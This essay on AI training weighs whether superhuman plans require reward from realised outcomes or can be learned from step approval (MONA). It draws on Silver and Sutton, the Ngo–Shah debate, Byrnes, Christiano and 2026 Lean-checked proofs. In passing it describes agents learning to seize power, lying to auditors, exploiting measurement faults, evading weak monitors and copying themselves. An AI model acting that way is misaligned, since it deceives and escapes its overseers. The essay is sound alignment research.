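A system can credit a poor-looking program with what later grew out of it only if somebody builds the later program and measures it. Several researchers argue that no forecast could replace such measurements once an agent's plans go beyond human understanding. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some superhuman plans contain steps whose value no available rater can foresee.
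2. Step approval does not reinforce such steps.
3. Only reward from realised outcomes can reinforce them.

A realised outcome is one that happened, not one that somebody predicted or simulated. If all three premises are true, an agent whose only signal is step approval will not learn superhuman plans, however long it trains.

### The case against prejudgement

Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" if it measures an action's effect on the environment, and "human prejudgement" if an expert scores the action without seeing that effect. People can give either kind of reward. An expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is giving a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton write that prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater underrates.

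They also argue from the history of science. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by running experiments. This is a good argument that somebody has to observe the world, but it doesn't show that the agent's reward has to depend on the outcomes of its actions. A physicist whose experiment fails can rate the next proposal differently, and MONA lets a rater use everything that happened before the step being rated. But such a rater cannot reward the agent for an experiment that nobody saw any reason to run.

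In a 2020 debate with Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo objected that useful approval amounts to a prediction of outcomes. To rate a step in an unfamiliar task, the rater has to predict what it will lead to and then judge how good that would be. Ngo asked why anyone would predict the outcome when they could look at it instead. He also doubted that using approval would add much safety. For example, if a rater predicts well and approves whatever leads to more berries, the agent will learn to acquire power and resources, because these help it collect berries. Shah replied that the rater would disapprove when they saw the agent trying to take over the world.

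Shah also said that people judge actions mostly by habits and rules of thumb, not by predicting consequences. Most people, he said, reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and they do so without adding up the results. A rater could likewise approve of a programmer's careful test without predicting its result. Ngo accepted that rewarding good habits of thought would answer his objection if someone could specify them, but he expected specifying them to be very hard. Go is evidence for Ngo's view, since its proverbs were habits of this kind and AlphaGo won by breaking some of them.

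By the end, the two agreed on the source of their disagreement. Shah thought that training an agent more intelligent than its rater would probably require judging the consequences of its actions, but he expected raters with AI assistance to remain more intelligent than the agent.

### Worse than the rater

Steven Byrnes's objection applies even to projects that people could carry out themselves. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he imagines an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it goes out and that the boss will then judge the draft. This employee cares about the reply, or next week's meeting, only as far as the boss would have anticipated them. Byrnes expects a project run this way to go much worse than if the boss had done the work alone.

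Theorem C.4 guarantees that the agent does at least as well as its rater, but only if the rater scores every action accurately. Byrnes doubts that auditors can do this after the agent has spent weeks on a project they have not followed. In one of his examples, an agent working on a laser sensor for cars proposes buying a safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. It may be lying, since training rewards whatever proposal looks best in an audit. The auditors can judge whether the document would resolve their own uncertainty, but not whether it would resolve the agent's.

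The earlier example, in which running a test subtracts 1 from the final value, shows what this might lose. Option A is worth 5, and the rater thinks that option B is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If the agent already knows that B is worth 10 but can't convince the rater, the rater scores the test 6.5 and B only 5. The agent runs an unnecessary test and ends with 9 instead of 10. If the rater is instead wrongly certain that B is worth nothing, the rater refuses the test and the agent ends with 5. Neither mistake would ruin a long project by itself, but such a project may contain hundreds of these decisions.

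Byrnes concludes that the loss of capability is "potentially infinite", meaning that an advanced AI trained this way might achieve nothing of significance. He has in mind an AI that learns a model of the world, plans with that model, and learns from reward to predict how good its plans are, as he thinks the human brain does over a lifetime. He warns that his conclusion may not hold for language models, and he thinks the systems of his day might have lost no capability, or even gained some. This caveat matters because a language model has already learned a great deal about planning from human writing. Its raters need only improve on that ability, whereas a system that learns mainly from reward would depend on them for much more. Byrnes also worries that his objections have good answers he did not look hard enough for.

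### Approving a step without understanding it

A rater could approve a step they don't understand because the agent has been right before. But a rater who simply trusts the agent gives every proposal the same high score, so training does not favour one proposal over another. The premise that step approval does not reinforce incomprehensible steps therefore still holds. The rater's trust is also based on past outcomes.

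When the agent can easily try a surprising step, raters do better to approve a trial without knowing its result and judge the step afterwards. This weakens the argument that superhuman plans require reward from realised outcomes, at least for plans whose strange steps the agent can test in advance. Trials do not help with a plan that produces its benefits only after the agent has committed to all of it.

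Something an agent learned before this training began may also lead it to take a step no rater would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the agent will behave. Still, if raters score such a step below the alternatives, training will make it rarer.

### Accepting the loss

Farquhar and colleagues largely accept the argument but dispute that losing superhuman plans is a reason to use outcome reward. AlphaGo found strategies beyond what experts could understand. Better oversight can help experts understand more, but perhaps not everything an agent might find, so MONA limits the agent to strategies that experts can understand. The agent therefore misses excellent strategies as well as harmful ones. Whether avoiding the harmful ones is worth missing the excellent ones depends on the stakes and on how likely training is to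 find each kind.

Suppose outcome reward would teach an agent ten strategies that nobody understands. Nine are real discoveries worth 1 each, and the tenth exploits a fault in the measurement and does harm of size *L*. Nobody can tell which one is harmful, so the developer can't discard it and keep the other nine. Outcome reward is then worth using only if *L* is below 9. In Go, *L* is close to zero, because the worst result is a lost game. For an agent that controls a company's money, or can copy itself to other computers, *L* could exceed the value of all nine discoveries.

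Silver and Sutton would try to reduce *L* by correcting the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, for example, a network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and would change the combination when the user was dissatisfied. This works if the user notices the problem in time, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody does. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They would consider MONA even for less advanced systems if a developer could not tolerate some kind of hidden failure, even rarely, and did not trust the monitor to catch every case.

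Paul Christiano illustrates the same choice with the example of a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can build it and see whether it works, or they can refuse. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large part of what AI could do. Christiano hopes that debate between AI systems will let people judge such designs, but he doesn't know whether it can work. He compares it to asking someone who knows no calculus to decide between two quantum physicists.

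He also points out that developers compete, so one that rejects all incomprehensible designs may fall behind a rival that builds them and keeps those that work. Byrnes similarly measures the capability lost to step approval by asking how much more powerful an AI another team could build using any method it liked. A developer that accepts this loss therefore needs its rivals to accept it too, or needs a task for which the best comprehensible plan is good enough.

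### A proof that nobody had understood

Proof checkers are an exception to the assumption so far that a score comes either from a forecast or from waiting to see what happens. Lean, the best-known one, is a programming language in which a computer can verify every inference in a proof. The check doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing where a step leads or on how the world reacts.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation would do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). A day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean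 certificate, but that apparently almost none of the collection's proofs had yet been understood by any human.

He quoted messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction that she called alien. It also relied on earlier work, with no explanation of how it got round known impossibility results. She still thought there might be a proof based on a different code, which she considered natural. A rater with her views would probably have scored the natural code higher at the start and steered the agent away from the proof it found. That code may work too, but nobody has yet used it to prove the conjecture.

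Experts can also be wrong about which answer to look for. Aaronson lists a solution to a quantum computing problem that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. If raters had approved only the direction that seemed more promising, the agent would have tried to prove something false.

These proofs support the premise that some superhuman plans contain steps whose value raters cannot foresee. If a realised outcome means something that happens in the world after the work is finished, the proofs also count against the premise that only realised outcomes can reinforce such steps. An agent could find a proof in isolation, and a checker could reward it immediately.

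| What scores the work | Does someone have to foresee each step's value? | Does someone have to wait for the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's forecast | Yes | No |
| Proof checker | No | No |
| Simulator | No, but someone has to trust the simulator | No |
| Small trial | No, but someone has to judge whether the result will carry over | Yes, for a short time |
| Realised outcome | No | Yes |

Silver and Sutton would not accept proof checking as a counterexample, because they count a proof system as an environment and its verdicts as experience. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with such a system. They also count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded rewards. The ceiling they describe applies to judging work without testing it, which is a more plausible claim than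 that every reward has to come from events in the world.

Proof checking fits MONA less well. If an agent works in isolation and then submits a finished proof, the checker's verdict is an immediate reward, which MONA allows. But an agent that submits part of a proof, reads the error message and tries again takes many steps, and rewarding the early steps for the final success would be ordinary outcome reward. This poses little danger, because the agent can't get an invalid proof accepted or change what counts as valid unless it finds a bug in the software.

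### What is known about the training

We can't tell from the Unique Games proof which reward made it possible. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the collection took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but it does not describe the model's training. An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), describes open problems as a way to evaluate models during development, so the famous proofs may have been tests rather than training tasks.

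Rewards from tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, such as proofs and programs, probably contributed to the 2026 results, but the evidence is indirect. TechSpot describes a growing effort to train models on such tasks. According to The Decoder, an earlier OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems was a general-purpose reasoning system developed with reinforcement learning. Critics complained that OpenAI disclosed too little about it. The published record doesn't rule out other rewards, and AlphaProof is much better evidence that checked results can take a prover beyond human examples.

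A checker also verifies only the statement it receives. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The proof settles a version of the official problem in which an external force acts on the fluid. Lean can confirm that the proof settles this version, but only a person can decide whether it was the version worth settling. Some results also have no formal version, so someone still has to read and judge the argument. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats a warning from the company's files that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

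Few plans can be checked the way a proof can. An engineer can check a finished aircraft design against a list of requirements, but no program can check whether airlines will buy the aircraft.

### From short tasks to long ones

Shah observed that nobody can wait 100 years to score an action, so either the rater or the agent has to predict what the action will lead to. He preferred the rater because people can't yet trust an agent to choose what they would consider good. His point also limits the case for outcome reward, because any agent that did carry out a century-long superhuman plan could not have learned it from the plan's outcome.

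The same difficulty arises in one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, an agent that tries to reduce global warming and is rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide. One research decision could take decades to affect the atmosphere, and the effect could be far too small to detect. An agent that plans with their proposed world model would also rely on foresight, but it would have learned that foresight from results that came sooner.

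Both sides therefore need foresight learned on short tasks to work on long ones. Some of that foresight should carry over. An agent that has learned to find bugs in one-hour programming tasks will probably find them in a one-year project. But it may also have learned to skip documentation, which saves ten minutes and does no harm if the project ends within the hour. In the one-year project, a colleague may lose an afternoon to each missing explanation. Training on more one-hour tasks would only strengthen the habit, because those tasks end before the missing documentation causes any harm.

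Stringing short forecasts together doesn't remove the problem, because their errors can add up and a harm that appears only after a month would still be missing from every one-day forecast.

The work on the Navier–Stokes equations offers some evidence that ability can carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI began training the model on August 28, 2026, and started the project on September 1. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and the model could hardly have completed even one attempt that long in four days of training. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version during the project, but that version had trained for eight days at most. The model must have relied mainly on what it had learned from shorter attempts, or from earlier training that OpenAI does not describe.

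This evidence has several weaknesses. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and each may have handled only short pieces of the problem. People also supplied some of the foresight. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI's researchers judged that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising target and moved other agents to it. They also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. Mathematics also has no customers or competitors whose reactions might take months to appear.

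Evidence from software and machine-learning projects is less encouraging. Pan and colleagues' models improved on unseen tasks after learning from past outcomes, but the models they tested did far worse when the deciding evidence had not yet appeared. Researchers could test a rater's foresight directly by training it on the outcomes of tasks lasting up to a day, freezing it, and comparing its scores for the steps of month-long projects with how those projects ended. If the scores were still accurate, developers could train agents for long projects without waiting for those projects to finish.

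### Needed in principle, needed in practice, or cheaper

People who say that superhuman plans require outcome reward may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Superhuman plans do not, in principle, require reward from realised outcomes. Theorem C.3 shows that a rater with perfect foresight could train an optimal agent, and a chess tablebase gives such foresight without anyone playing a game. Outside games, someone has to observe how customers, living cells or financial markets respond. But the observations can come from other people's results, or from what the agent has seen earlier in the same task, so the agent's reward still doesn't have to depend on the results of its own actions.

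The claim that outcomes are needed in practice is about the raters that developers can hire or build. It is strongest when an agent is already better than its raters and results are quick and trustworthy, as in Go. It is weaker when a rater with AI helpers still knows more than the agent. In mathematics, a checker's verdict can replace real-world outcomes. Outcome reward is impractical for plans that take decades.

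Even where raters could replace outcomes as the source of reward, using outcomes may take less labour. AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games, which contained about 5.8 billion moves at roughly 200 moves per game. Reviewing 1% of those moves for an hour each would take 58 million hours, or about 29,000 people working for a year, whereas a program can apply the rules to determine the winner of every game with almost no labour. Ratings give an agent more information than a single result does, so it might need far fewer games. With a thousandth as many games, the reviews would still occupy 29 people for a year.

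A clinical trial may take five years and cost millions of dollars, while a panel of specialists can judge a proposed dose in a week. An agent that designs treatments would therefore have to learn mostly from the panel's judgements. The few affordable trials might be more useful for checking the panel's forecasts than for rewarding the agent.
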